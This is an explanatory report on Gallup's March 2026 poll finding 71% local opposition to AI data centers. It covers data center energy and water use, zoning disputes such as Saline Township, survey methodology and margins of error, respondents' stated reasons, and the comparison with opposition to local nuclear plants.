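# Gallup's March 2026 poll on local AI data centers: what 71% opposition means

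## AI data centers and why towns came to fight over them

An AI data center is a large building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers that train or run artificial intelligence systems. Companies are building them across the United States faster than the electricity system can easily supply them, and since about 2023 many of the communities chosen as sites have tried to keep them out. In March 2026, the polling company Gallup asked Americans whether they would favor or oppose an AI data center in their area, and 71% opposed it, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Not in my backyard*.

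In *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts*, a policy brief from the Rockefeller Institute of Government, Scott (2026) traces data centers back to the room-sized computers of the 1940s. The term caught on later, when personal computers and the internet gave organizations a reason to keep their data in one central place. Email, streaming video and online shopping depend on these buildings. Google built the first "hyperscale" data center in The Dalles, Oregon, in 2006. Definitions of "hyperscale" vary, but analysts usually require at least 5,000 servers (the computers that store and process data) and often a power draw above 100 megawatts.

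Ordinary servers rely on general-purpose processors, while AI work mostly runs on graphics processors, which do huge numbers of calculations at once. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026), a typical general-purpose data-center processor is rated at 150 to 350 watts, and an advanced graphics chip at 350 to 700. Graphics chips also spend less time at low load, because training a model can keep them near full load for hours or days at a stretch. Developers link hundreds or more of them into one cluster.

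### Power, water and land

The resulting buildings use far more electricity than a data center a bank or hospital might own. Scott puts the average company-owned facility at 5 to 10 megawatts, about what 4,000 to 8,000 homes use. A 100-megawatt site uses as much as about 80,000 homes. Pew Research Center's *What we know about energy use at U.S. data centers*, which draws on the International Energy Agency, says a typical AI-focused hyperscale site uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, and the largest ones under construction will use 20 times that.

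Most of the electricity goes to the computers, which turn nearly all of it into heat, so the second big use is cooling. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026) puts cooling at about 40% of a data center's electricity use. That is probably too high for the newest sites, since Pew reports a range from about 7% at efficient hyperscale facilities to over 30% at less efficient company-owned ones.

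Data centers use water because evaporating it is a cheap way to remove heat. In a cooling tower, water runs over hot surfaces and some of it evaporates, so the operator has to keep replacing it. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that a 100-megawatt data center uses roughly 190,000 gallons a day on site, averaged across cooling methods. An operator can avoid most of this by cooling with air, but that takes more electricity. One equipment vendor says water-cooled systems may need as little as half the power of air-cooled ones. A town that negotiates for lower water use may therefore get a data center that draws more power from the grid.

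A data center is supposed to keep running through a blackout, typically on diesel generators that sit idle most of the year. One site in Loudoun County, Virginia, has 245 of them, according to Wiseman's (2026) survey of data center policy for an energy law center at Penn State. The generators, the cooling equipment and sometimes a private power plant all need room around the main building. The largest projects under way in Missouri cover 400 to 900 acres, and Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana will cover about 3,650, the size of a big city's airport.

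Sites that large are easier to find in rural areas. Pew Research Center's *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* (2026) reports that the United States had more than 3,000 operating data centers in April 2026 and over 1,500 more in some stage of development. Rural areas had 13% of the existing centers and 67% of the planned ones. Many people now facing a proposal therefore live in places that have never had a data center, or much industry of any kind.

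Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, the chief "hyperscalers," control most of the world's hyperscale capacity, according to the South Dakota Legislative Research Council. Teirstein and Yoder report in *America's data center backlash is bipartisan* that four tech companies were on course to spend $670 billion on AI-related infrastructure in 2026. Often a specialist developer finds the land, gets the permits and puts up the building for a tenant, so the company that will use the computers doesn't appear at the town hall.

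Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, estimate that data centers of all kinds used 4.7% of US electricity in 2024. Their central projection for 2030 is 11.8%, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. They base these figures on shipments of servers and chips, and most of the uncertainty comes from AI servers. Bove (2026), in *Half of all new electricity demand in the U.S. last year*, reports that data centers accounted for half of the growth in US demand in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency. Such projections warrant some caution because companies announce more than they build. Lawson and colleagues cite a May 2026 Goldman Sachs analysis that expected only 50% to 60% of the capacity scheduled for the next year or two to open on time.

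### Who says yes or no

Local governments mostly decide whether a data center can be built on a given piece of land, though the federal government has been pushing for more of them, and President Trump signed an order in July 2025 to speed up federal permits. A zoning ordinance divides a town or county into districts and lists what owners may build in each. Farmland zoning seldom allows a data center, so the developer asks for a rezoning. A planning commission usually reviews the request first, and then an elected township board, city council or county commission votes on it.

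Electricity is regulated separately. State utility commissions regulate what electric companies charge, and regional grid operators decide whether a large new customer can connect to the transmission lines they control. State agencies also handle most air and water permits, often under authority delegated by the federal government. Many states also try to attract data centers. Scott cites a count by the advocacy group Good Jobs First, which found that 36 states have subsidies specifically for data centers and that only 11 of those states disclose the recipients.

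Residents raise all their objections at the zoning hearing, including those about electric rates, because that is the meeting they can attend, but the zoning board has no power over rates.

### How a grid upgrade reaches a household bill

A ratepayer is a household or business that pays an electric utility's regulated rates. The word goes back to a bargain states struck with utilities in the early 1900s. Each utility got a monopoly over its territory, and in exchange a regulator had to approve its prices. Some states have since opened power generation to competition, but the wires are still mostly a monopoly, so a ratepayer who dislikes their cost can't switch to another provider.

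Regulators set rates so that the utility recovers its approved costs across all the electricity it sells. A big new customer raises both the costs and the sales. For example, a hypothetical utility with costs of $500 million a year and sales of 5 billion kilowatt-hours charges an average of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A new data center then buys another 1 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If the utility has spare capacity and can serve it for an extra $50 million, the average rate falls to about 9.2 cents and everyone pays a little less. If the utility needs new lines and a new power plant, and the extra cost is $150 million, the average rises to about 10.8 cents. The average stays the same if each new kilowatt-hour costs as much to supply as the old ones did on average.

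The worst case for the neighbors is that a utility builds for a data center that never opens, or opens at half the planned size. They keep paying for the construction through their rates, without the expected sales to help cover it.

There is a second route, through the wholesale market. In much of the country, power plants compete in auctions to supply electricity, and when demand grows faster than supply the price can go up for every buyer in the region, including people who live hundreds of miles from the nearest server. (Whether data centers have in fact raised bills is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on the place and the year.)

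Regulators sort electricity customers into classes and argue over how much of each cost belongs to which class, so customers don't all pay the same average rate. Several states have been using this system to write special rates for very large customers, so that a data center pays for the equipment it makes necessary. Pennsylvania's commission proposed a model of this kind in November 2025, with a threshold of 50 megawatts, according to the NC Clean Energy Technology Center's *U.S. Data Center Gold Rush Drives Surge in New Utility Tariffs*. On March 4, 2026, two days into Gallup's interviewing, Trump announced a Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which tech companies promise to cover the full cost of their own power and infrastructure. Lawson and colleagues note that the pledge has no enforcement mechanism.

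### The disputes, 2023 to early 2026

The United States has few central records of local politics, so for a while the evidence of a backlash was mostly anecdotal. For *Local community opposition to data centers is clear and growing*, Rauh, Reece and Simko (2026) searched nearly 150,000 transcripts of recorded local government meetings in 48 states. The share of meetings that mentioned data centers rose from less than 1% at the start of 2023 to nearly 10% by March 2026. Over the same period, mentions of casinos and drug treatment clinics, which residents also often oppose, stayed roughly flat.

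Rauh and colleagues also used a language model to sort about 10,000 passages by speaker and tone. Passages in which only officials spoke leaned positive by nearly 25 percentage points, while those in which most speakers were members of the public leaned negative by about 60. The model mislabeled some passages but rarely labeled support as opposition or the reverse. A larger caveat is that people who attend zoning hearings tend to be the ones who are upset, so transcripts can show that opposition has grown louder without showing what share of the town agrees with it.

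The dollar value of blocked or delayed projects is another rough measure of local opposition. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI firm 10a Labs, estimated that opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion worth of projects by March 2025, as Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court* reported. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* gives $156 billion for 2025. Teirstein and Yoder report at least 75 stalled or blocked projects worth roughly $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. These totals overstate how much building opponents have prevented, because they count a six-month delay the same as a cancellation and because individual projects have become much more expensive, but the upward trend is hard to doubt.

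Saline Township, a farming community of 2,277 people in southeastern Michigan, is one of the better documented cases. The developer Related Digital wanted to rezone 575 acres of farmland and use 250 of them for a data center serving OpenAI and the cloud company Oracle. On September 10, 2025, the township board rejected the rezoning, 4 to 1. The treasurer said that the project conflicted with the township's master plan and that the fire and emergency services weren't ready for it, according to Planet Detroit (2025). "We're a farming rural township, and that's what we want to stay," the township supervisor, James Marion, told Inside Climate News.

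Two days later Related Digital and the landowners sued. They argued that Saline's zoning was exclusionary, which in Michigan can be the case when a township has an industrial zoning category but no land zoned for it, as in Saline. The township's lawyers thought the case would be hard to win, and the landowners were ready to add a claim for money damages. In October the board voted 4 to 1 to settle, with only Marion opposed.

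The township's settlement provides $8 million for area fire services, $4 million to preserve farmland and $2 million for community projects. It also caps noise at 55 decibels and prohibits using water for cooling. One resident, Tim Bruneau, objected that cooling without water would use more energy and that the township could have asked for far more money. Supporters could point to the economic benefits of the project, which The Livingston Post's *After initial rejection, Saline Township Board agrees to data center* (2025) described as the largest one-time investment in Michigan's history, with 2,500 union construction jobs.

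After the settlement, Kathryn Haushalter, who lives 256 yards from the site, asked the court to let her join the case and alleged that the board had approved the deal in secret. The township replied that the vote was public and that a clerical error had made it look otherwise (Planet Detroit, 2025). A judge denied her request in February 2026, ruling only on whether she had a right to take part.

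Meanwhile, the state's utility commission had approved the power contract, WXYZ reported. The data center will draw more than a gigawatt, about 25% of the current peak capacity of DTE, the local utility. DTE says existing customers' rates won't rise because of it. Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, says the public versions of the contracts are too heavily redacted to prove that. Major construction was well under way by April, according to Michigan Public's *Saline Township data center* (2026).

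Other places have tried to adopt a moratorium, a temporary legal halt on approving or building new data centers, before a developer's proposal forces them to decide. The usual purpose is to give officials time to write rules they don't yet have. Merrillville, Indiana, adopted a one-year moratorium so it could watch a neighboring project, according to Mural (2026), in *Harvard scholar*. States sometimes oppose such limits. Hood County, Texas, rejected a six-month moratorium after a state senator urged the attorney general to intervene, and a West Virginia law bars counties and cities from limiting data centers at all.

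People usually call this sort of resistance NIMBY, short for "not in my backyard." Strictly, the term describes someone who accepts that a thing should be built but objects to having it near home. People also use it loosely for anyone who opposes a local project. A farmer who would be content to see the data center built two counties over is a NIMBY in the strict sense, while a neighbor who thinks nobody should build data centers is not. Both would oppose the project at a rezoning hearing.

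Gallup has polled Americans since the 1930s, and every March it runs a telephone survey on the environment. In 2026 it asked about AI data centers for the first time. It modeled the main question on one about nuclear power plants that it had been asking since 2001.

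## What Gallup asked and what it found

Gallup got the 71% figure from telephone interviews with 1,000 adults between March 2 and March 18, 2026. It did not ask them for their reasons, but in April it ran a separate web survey on why people favored or opposed a local data center. Gallup published both sets of results on May 13. News reports often merged them, although only the telephone poll measured how many Americans are opposed.

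### The March sample

Gallup (2026) found its respondents by random digit dialing, which uses computer-generated random phone numbers and so can include unlisted ones. It reached at least 80% of respondents on cell phones and the rest on landlines, across all 50 states and the District of Columbia. Interviewers spoke Spanish with people who mainly speak Spanish. On landlines, they chose the household member with the next birthday, because otherwise the survey would overrepresent people who usually answer the phone.

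The people who take part in a survey never match the population exactly, so Gallup weighted the answers. Suppose 45% of respondents had a college degree, compared with 36% of all adults. Each graduate would then count as 0.8 of a person (36 divided by 45), and everyone else would count as a little more than one. Gallup weighted by gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education, region, population density, party identification and the kind of phone a person has. It also adjusted for people with both a landline and a cell phone, who have two chances of getting a call.

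Party is the most debatable item on that list. Age and education can be matched to census figures, but the census doesn't record party, and people change which party they identify with. Gallup used the average of its three most recent polls as the target. This choice hardly affects the result here, because total opposition ran from 63% among Republicans to 75% among Democrats. If Gallup had put the Republican share 5 points too low, correcting it would lower the 71% by only about 0.6 points.

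Weighting can't correct for a difference that Gallup didn't measure. If people who dislike data centers are more willing to talk to pollsters than other people of the same age, education and party, the poll will overstate opposition. That is probably a small problem here, since people usually agree to an interview before they know what it will cover.

### The question and the answers

The interviewer asked people how they felt about the construction of "a data center in your area" whose purpose was to support AI technology in the United States. Gallup got these answers:

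| Answer | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Strongly favor | 7% |
| Somewhat favor | 20% |
| Somewhat oppose | 23% |
| Strongly oppose | 48% |
| No opinion | 3% |

The percentages add up to 101% because of rounding. Total support was 27% and total opposition 71%. Some reports got these numbers slightly wrong. *The AI Backlash Arrives* (Goddard, 2026), for example, gave support as 25%.

Confusing total opposition with strong opposition is a more serious mistake. The Washington Times (2026) reported that 56% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans had a "not in my backyard" attitude toward data centers, but these figures count only those who were strongly opposed. A reader would conclude that most Republicans don't mind a local data center, when most oppose one.

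The wording is fairly neutral. It leaves out jobs, tax revenue, water and electric bills, any of which could sway people. It does say the data center is for AI, which may reduce support somewhat. The blogger Andy Masley points to polling in which an AI data center gets meaningfully less support than a traditional one, though he notes that this may be because people know the AI ones are bigger.

One respondent may take "in your area" to mean across the road, and another the far side of the county. The question also doesn't specify size, and data centers range from a few megawatts to more than a gigawatt. Most respondents were presumably reacting to a general idea of a data center, since they weren't asked about a particular proposal. Residents voting on a real project know the site, the developer and the terms, and could well be more or less hostile than the poll suggests.

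Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* concludes that most Americans seem to be taking a "not in my backyard" attitude. That is right in the loose sense that most oppose data centers near them. But Gallup's results include no question about building data centers elsewhere, so they can't show how many of the 71% object only to local ones.

### How strongly people feel

About two thirds of opponents were strongly opposed, while only about a quarter of supporters were strongly in favor. Strong opponents outnumbered strong supporters by nearly seven to one. This imbalance may help explain why public comments in the meeting transcripts that Rauh and colleagues studied were so negative.

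Gallup infers from this intensity that proposed data centers are likely to set off local activism and lawsuits, and that politicians who support one in their area are taking a risk. The inference is reasonable, but Gallup didn't ask whether people would attend a meeting or change their vote over a data center, and saying "strongly oppose" on the phone takes little effort.

The interviewer offered only the four answers, with no neutral option such as "neither" or "not sure." People could volunteer that they had no opinion, but only 3% did. Pollsters often leave out the middle option because many people who pick it lean one way when pressed. But this means someone who has barely thought about data centers has to choose a side, and will probably choose "somewhat." RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* cites an Economist/YouGov poll in which 60% opposed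 a new data center in their community and 24% supported it, which leaves 16% on neither side.

So some of the 71% don't hold a firm view. But even if everyone who answered "somewhat oppose" really had no view, and everyone who answered "somewhat favor" meant it, opponents would still outnumber supporters, 48% to 27%. A neutral option could have lowered total opposition considerably, but it's hard to see how it could have put supporters ahead.

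Gallup had never asked the question before, so its poll can't show whether opposition is rising. HotHardware's *70% of Americans Oppose Local Data Centers* describes a jump from about 47% in late 2025 to roughly 70% in the March survey. The 47% seems to come from another pollster, since da Costa's *7 Out Of 10 Americans Reject AI Data Centers In Their Area* gives 47% to 70% as a range across surveys by Redfin/Ipsos and Gallup. Opposition may well have grown over those months, but comparing two pollsters with different methods is weak evidence of it.

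### The margin of error

Gallup gives a margin of sampling error of plus or minus 4 percentage points at the 95% confidence level. If Gallup repeated the survey many times with new random samples, about 95% of the results would be within 4 points of the result it would get by interviewing every adult in the same way.

The textbook formula for the margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who gave an answer and n is the number of people in the sample. For p = 0.5 and n = 1,000 it gives 3.1 points. Gallup's margin is larger because it includes the effect of weighting. When some people count for more than others, chance differences between individuals matter more, and the sample becomes less informative than its size suggests. A margin of 4 points is what a simple random sample of about 600 people would have. (Gallup rounds its margin to a whole number, so the 600 is approximate.)

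The 4 points apply to a result of 50%, where the margin is widest. It narrows as a result moves away from 50%, in proportion to √(p(1 − p)):

- At 50%, √(0.50 × 0.50) = 0.500.
- At 71%, √(0.71 × 0.29) = 0.454.
- The margin at 71% is therefore 4 × 0.454/0.500, or about 3.6 points.

With a margin of error of about 4 points, total opposition is between about 67% and 75% and total support is between about 23% and 31%, so sampling error can't explain why opponents outnumber supporters. The 48% who are strongly opposed could be anywhere from 44% to 52%, so the poll doesn't establish whether a majority of Americans are strongly opposed.

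Sampling error is also the easiest error to calculate, and probably not the biggest one here. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026) reports 49% opposition to new local data centers in a survey that also ended in March. The 22-point gap from Gallup's 71% is far too big to be chance, so it must come mostly from differences in how the two organizations found people and what they asked.

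### What people heard before the question

Gallup asked the data center question in its annual survey on the environment. Earlier in the interview, people rated how much they personally worried about each of several environmental problems, which were read to them in random order. One was the environmental impact of AI data centers: 46% worried about it a great deal, 24% a fair amount, 16% only a little and 13% not at all, while 2% had no opinion.

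This could have raised opposition in two ways. First, the list reminded people of the environmental case against data centers shortly before they gave their overall opinion, without a similar reminder of jobs or tax revenue. Second, people like to be consistent, so someone who has just told an interviewer that data centers worry them a great deal may feel awkward about supporting one in their area a few minutes later.

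The usual way to measure such an effect is to ask half the sample the questions in the opposite order. Gallup varied the order of the questions about a local data center and a local nuclear plant. But its published results include no comparison group whose members said whether they favored or opposed a data center before rating their worry.

The question order probably had a modest effect. To turn an even split into 71% opposition, the earlier questions would have had to move 21% of all adults from one side to the other, an unusually large order effect. Gallup also found that 52% of people who said they weren't worried about the quality of the environment opposed a local data center, and reminding people of a problem that doesn't worry them shouldn't change their answers much. The order may have added a few points to total opposition and turned some mild opponents into strong ones.

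Gallup observes that the answers on worry largely mirror those on construction. The totals nearly match, with 70% worried at least a fair amount and 71% opposed, but that doesn't show that the same people are in both groups. Based on these totals alone, the share who are both worried and opposed could be anywhere from 41% to 70%.

A later poll, by AP-NORC and the University of Chicago's Energy Policy Institute, also found this worry. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that 53% of respondents were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier.

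### The April follow-up

To learn people's reasons, Gallup surveyed 2,054 members of the Gallup Panel, a standing group of people who have agreed to take its surveys (Bonifield, 2026, *Americans do not want AI data centers in their backyards*). Gallup asked an open-ended question, which people answered in their own words, and then sorted the answers into categories. This avoids suggesting reasons to people, as a ready-made list might. But people tend to write down the first thing or two that occurs to them, so they may not mention a reason they would readily agree with.

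Feedbagel's *Gallup* (2026) wrongly combines the two samples into a single survey of over 3,000 adults. Engadget's *Americans really don't want AI data centers close to their homes* wrongly attributes the reasons to the 1,000 people in the March survey. Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026) correctly treats the April survey as separate. The 71% has the precision of the smaller sample. Because the reasons come from different people, readers can't use them to check, for example, whether those who worried most in March were the ones who mentioned water.

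Gallup's article describes the main groups of reasons. The news site Zeale and The Washington Times give percentages for most of them, and Gizmodo's *Americans Would Rather Live by a Nuclear Power Plant* adds some of the less common reasons.

| Reason for opposing | Share of opponents | What people mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Effects on resources | 50% | Water use (18%), energy use (18%), other environmental impacts, loss of farmland and wildlife |
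| Quality of life | 22% | Property values, traffic, population, health, the amount of land |
| Cost of living and utility bills | 20% | Higher utility bills and energy costs (15%), other living costs, the cost of construction |
| Pollution | 16% | Noise, air, water, light and heat |
| Negative views of AI | 14% | Dislike or distrust of AI |
| Specific concerns about AI | 13% | Misuse, ethics, privacy, relying on it too much |
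| Job loss | 12% | AI replacing human workers |

Press accounts disagree on two of these categories. Gizmodo and Government Technology both put pollution at 14%, but Gallup's article puts it at 16%. They may have used the figure for broader environmental impacts, which RealClearPolling puts at 14% and Gallup counted under resources. The Washington Times lists "economic impacts" at 14%, separately from living costs. Job loss, at 12%, probably makes up most of that 14%.

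The shares in the table add up to 147% because people could give more than one reason, and an opponent's answer fell into about one and a half categories on average. The 50% for resources is therefore the share who mentioned resources at all. Gallup's categories don't rank anyone's reasons, so someone who wrote about traffic at length and added a few words about water would count once under each. Bonifield nevertheless calls resources the "top concern" of half the opponents, and Government Technology calls them the "biggest concern."

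Small differences in the table don't mean much either. If the panel split the way the March sample did, about 1,460 of its members were opponents, and a result of 14% would have a margin of error of nearly 2 points even before allowing for weighting. Negative views of AI, specific concerns about AI, and job loss are therefore practically tied.

### Where the categories blur

Gallup sums up the opponents' reasons as mostly environmental, but that depends a good deal on how it defined its categories. It counts energy use as a resource concern and higher utility bills as a cost concern, though both are about electricity. A person who writes that a data center will "use up all our power" could be thinking of carbon emissions, blackouts or next month's bill, and most people would call only the concern about emissions environmental.

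Roughly 18% to 33% of opponents had electricity in mind. Energy use came up in 18% of answers and higher utility or energy costs in 15%, so the total is 18% if everyone who mentioned costs also mentioned energy use, and 33% if nobody mentioned both. Electricity was therefore at least as common a reason as water use, also at 18%, and may have been nearly twice as common.

The categories also overlap on land. Loss of farmland counts as an effect on resources, while the Washington Examiner lists the size of the site under quality of life. A resident of a place like Saline Township who objects to a developer paving over 250 acres of fields could fall into either category, depending on their wording.

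### The supporters' reasons

Supporters agreed more on their reasons than opponents did. Two thirds mentioned economic benefits, including 55% who mentioned jobs and 13% who mentioned tax revenue, according to Gallup. Another 17% pointed to benefits for technology, Gizmodo reports, and only 3% said data centers would help the United States lead the market. According to Engadget, 10% mentioned some benefit to themselves, mostly that they already use AI, and 6% said AI was the future or inevitable.

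These percentages are less precise than the ones for opponents because far fewer people were in favor. If the panel split as it did in March, about 555 members would have been supporters, and a result near 50% would have a margin of error of at least 4 points. Jobs led every other reason by far too much for that to matter.

Supporters expect the data center to bring jobs to the area. Some opponents also mention jobs, but they fear that the AI running inside it will replace workers, in the area or elsewhere.

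Gallup must have counted each supporter once in the economic category, however many economic benefits they listed. Jobs and tax revenue alone add up to 68%, slightly more than the category's total of two thirds, and the category also includes housing, infrastructure and general economic benefits. If Gallup counted opponents the same way, which seems likely, half of them did mention resources.

### How many opponents mentioned AI

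Three of Gallup's categories are relevant to how much of the opposition is about AI itself: negative views of AI (14%), specific concerns about AI (13%) and job loss (12%). The published categories don't show how many people were in more than one of them, so the total can only be given as a range.

Among opponents, 14% expressed a negative view of AI, 13% had specific concerns about AI, and 12% mentioned job loss. Some people may be in more than one of these groups. If the two smaller groups fall entirely within the largest, 14% of opponents gave a reason related to AI. If the groups don't overlap at all, 39% did. So between 61% and 86% of opponents gave only other kinds of reasons.

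Other writers have calculated different ranges from the same results. Masley gets 14% to 27% because he leaves out job loss. He concludes that at least three quarters of opponents didn't mention AI, but the minimum is 73% on his own numbers and 61% if job loss counts. It probably should count, since people who fear that AI will replace workers are objecting to what the technology does. Mowshowitz's *The American People Really Hate Data Centers* quotes another commentator, Zac Hill, who puts the maximum at 41%, which is the total if you use the 14% for economic impacts instead of the 12% for job loss.

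The true total is probably nearer the top of the range. It could be as low as 14% only if those 14 people named nearly three AI-related reasons each, but the average opponent's answer fell into only one and a half categories of any kind. If naming one reason made a person neither more nor less likely to name another, the total would be 1 − (0.86 × 0.87 × 0.88), or about 34%. People who dislike AI for one reason are more likely to dislike it for another, which would lower that figure, but people also tend to write short answers and stop after one reason, which would raise it.

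If the April breakdown of reasons also holds for the 71% who were opposed in March, then between about 10% and 28% of all adults oppose a local data center and mention AI as a reason, and about 36% oppose one and mention resources.

These are the reasons people gave, which may differ from what moved them. Mowshowitz doubts that people know why they are opposed, and warns against breaking the opposition down in this way. Someone who distrusts AI might write about water because it sounds like a more respectable objection, or because they have just read an article about it. A person whose real worry is the view from their home may instead make a grander complaint about technology.

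## The comparison with nuclear power plants

In the same March interviews, Gallup asked people whether they would favor or oppose a nuclear power plant in their area. Total opposition was 53%, 18 points lower than for an AI data center. Several news outlets put that comparison in their headlines.

### Two nearly identical questions

Gallup asked the two questions one after the other, with the same four answer choices, and both asked about "construction" in "your area." For the nuclear plant, 18% of adults were strongly in favor, 27% somewhat in favor, 19% somewhat opposed and 34% strongly opposed, while 2% had no opinion. The same 1,000 people answered both questions, so the gap between the results can't be due to one sample having more people who dislike any kind of construction.

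Gallup also rotated the order of the two questions, so some people heard about the nuclear plant first and others about the data center. The order matters because a data center may sound mild to someone who has just been asked about a nuclear plant. Rotation spreads this effect across both questions but doesn't remove it, and Gallup's published tables combine the two orders.

The only substantive difference in wording is the stated purpose. Gallup described the nuclear plant as "one of the ways to provide electricity for the U.S." and the data center as supporting AI technology. Everyone uses electricity, but many people dislike AI or have no use for it. Respondents may have preferred living near a nuclear plant, or they may have preferred the reason for building it, and their answers don't show which. Gallup could have separated the two by leaving out the purpose for a random half of the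 sample.

Earlier questions in the interview may have widened the gap a little. Gallup's results show that right before this pair of questions, interviewers asked whether the country should put more or less emphasis on each of six energy sources, so people had just been thinking about where electricity comes from. The earlier question about worry over data centers may also have added a few points to opposition. These effects probably don't add up to 18 points.

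### Could the gap be chance?

The margin of error for a gap between two answers from the same people depends on how many of them answered the two questions differently, because someone who opposes both facilities adds one to each total and leaves the gap unchanged. If b is the share who oppose only the data center and c is the share who oppose only the nuclear plant, the gap is b − c and its margin is 1.96 × √((b + c − (b − c)²)/n). The best value for n is about 600, the size of a simple random sample that would be as precise as Gallup's weighted one.

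Gallup hasn't published b and c, but the totals limit what they can be:

- The overlap is largest if everyone who opposes the nuclear plant also opposes the data center. Then b is 18%, c is zero, and the margin is about 3 points.
- The overlap is smallest if as few people as possible oppose both. Since 71% and 53% add up to 124%, at least 24% must. Then b is 47%, c is 29%, and the margin is about 7 points.

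Even in the second case, the gap would be between about 11 and 25 points, so it is far too large to be chance.

### "Would rather live near"

Gallup did not ask respondents to choose between living near a data center and living near a nuclear power plant. Gioino's *Americans would rather live near a nuclear power plant* (2026) treats the gap in opposition as a preference. Government Technology's *Would you rather live by a nuclear power plant* does the same by presenting the result as the answer to such a choice.

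People's separate answers about the two facilities are weak evidence of which one they would choose. At least 18% of adults must have answered more favorably about the nuclear plant than the data center to produce the gap. The share could be as high as 66%, since the 34% who strongly opposed the nuclear plant could not have given the data center a lower answer. A majority may well prefer the nuclear plant, but the published totals are also consistent with a fifth of adults preferring it and most of the rest giving the same answer to both questions. Someone who strongly opposes both might still have a clear preference that these questions wouldn't detect.

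Distance may also explain part of the gap. Ann Bisconti, who has polled Americans about nuclear energy for decades, points out that surveys define "your area" in different ways and that acceptance rises when the pollster names a suitable place. Her *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2026), conducted online in May with 1,016 people, found that 70% would accept a small reactor next to one of the existing nuclear plants nearest to them. For many of them, that plant is presumably a long drive away. Gallup's respondents may likewise have pictured a reactor as farther from home than a data center.

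The safer statement is that more Americans object to a data center in their area than to a nuclear plant. A later poll points the same way. Mark (2026), in *Shocking statistic*, a blog post, relays figures from an August 2026 poll by Heatmap Pro, in which 44% supported a nearby nuclear plant and 15% a data center. (His headline also says that the public "would rather have" the nuclear plant.)

### Has nuclear opposition really never passed 63%?

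Gioino adds that opposition to a local nuclear plant has never exceeded 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001, and that opposition to local data centers was higher than that the first time Gallup asked about them. This matches Gallup's readings, but Gallup has asked the nuclear plant question only six times, and never between 2007 and 2026. The table shows these readings alongside answers to another Gallup question, about using nuclear energy to provide electricity for the country.

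| Year | Oppose a local nuclear plant | Strongly oppose a local plant | Oppose nuclear energy nationally | Local minus national |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 63% | 44% | 48% | 15 points |
| 2004 | 59% | 37% | 39% | 20 points |
| 2005 | 63% | 44% | 43% | 20 points |
| 2006 | 55% | 37% | 38% | 17 points |
| 2007 | 59% | 44% | 43% | 16 points |
| 2026 | 53% | 34% | – | – |

The 19 years without a Gallup reading include the Fukushima disaster of March 2011, when three reactors in Japan melted down after a tsunami. A month later, 67% of Americans opposed a nuclear plant within 50 miles of their home, according to ABC News/Washington Post's *Opposition to Nuclear Power Spikes* (2011). In that poll, 59% of all adults were strongly opposed, compared with the 48% Gallup found for data centers. In a CNN poll from March 2011, cited in Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Nuclear Energy*, 60% didn't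 want a plant in their community. These polls worded their questions differently from Gallup's, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they cast doubt on 63% as the peak of opposition.

The national question makes the comparison look even more doubtful. In 2016, 54% of Americans opposed using nuclear energy, the only majority against it that Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* reports since 1994. Local opposition had been 15 to 20 points higher than national opposition in every year when Gallup asked both questions. If that gap held in 2016, 69% to 74% would have opposed a local nuclear plant, about as many as opposed a local data center in 2026. This is a rough estimate because it extends a pattern from five early readings to a year nine years later.

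Gallup also asked about local nuclear plants before 2001, using different wording. According to Gallup, the share opposed to one was 45% in 1976, 60% just after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and 73% in June 1986, two months after Chernobyl. About 7 in 10 Americans have therefore opposed a type of local facility before, but opposition to data centers is unusual in having reached that level without an accident.

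Opposition to nuclear plants seems to have softened since the 2000s, although the older readings are imprecise. Carlson (2004), in *Public*, and Carroll (2006), in *Majority of Americans Support Use of Nuclear Energy*, both report half-samples of about 500 people with margins of error of 5 points. The fall from 59% in 2007 to 53% in 2026 could therefore be due to chance. The average of the five early readings, about 60%, is a better baseline, and a drop of 7 points from it is more than sampling error would usually produce. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) likewise describes local resistance as less pronounced than before. Opponents led supporters by 13 to 29 points in the 2000s and by 8 in 2026.

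In 2005, 71% opposition to a data center would have been only 8 points higher than opposition to a nuclear plant. More than half of today's 18-point gap exists because opposition to nuclear plants has fallen since then.

### Where the gap comes from

Gallup's tables for separate groups show that the gap is very uneven. These totals combine the somewhat and strongly opposed in Gallup's results:

| Group | Oppose a data center | Oppose a nuclear plant | Gap |
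|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68% | 38% | 30 points |
| Women | 76% | 67% | 9 points |
| Ages 18–34 | 74% | 47% | 27 points |
| Ages 35–54 | 73% | 49% | 24 points |
| Ages 55 and over | 69% | 59% | 10 points |

Men account for roughly three quarters of the overall gap. Most women oppose both facilities, by fairly similar margins, while most men oppose the data center and favor the nuclear plant. The gap is also mostly among adults under 55. The difference between men and women is 21 points, which is too large to be chance, since its margin of error is about 14 points even with the least favorable overlap. The age pattern is less certain because the groups are smaller.

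The gap between opposition to data centers and opposition to nuclear plants is almost the same across parties, at 20 points among Republicans and independents and 18 among Democrats. Republicans are less opposed than Democrats to both types of facility, by similar amounts.

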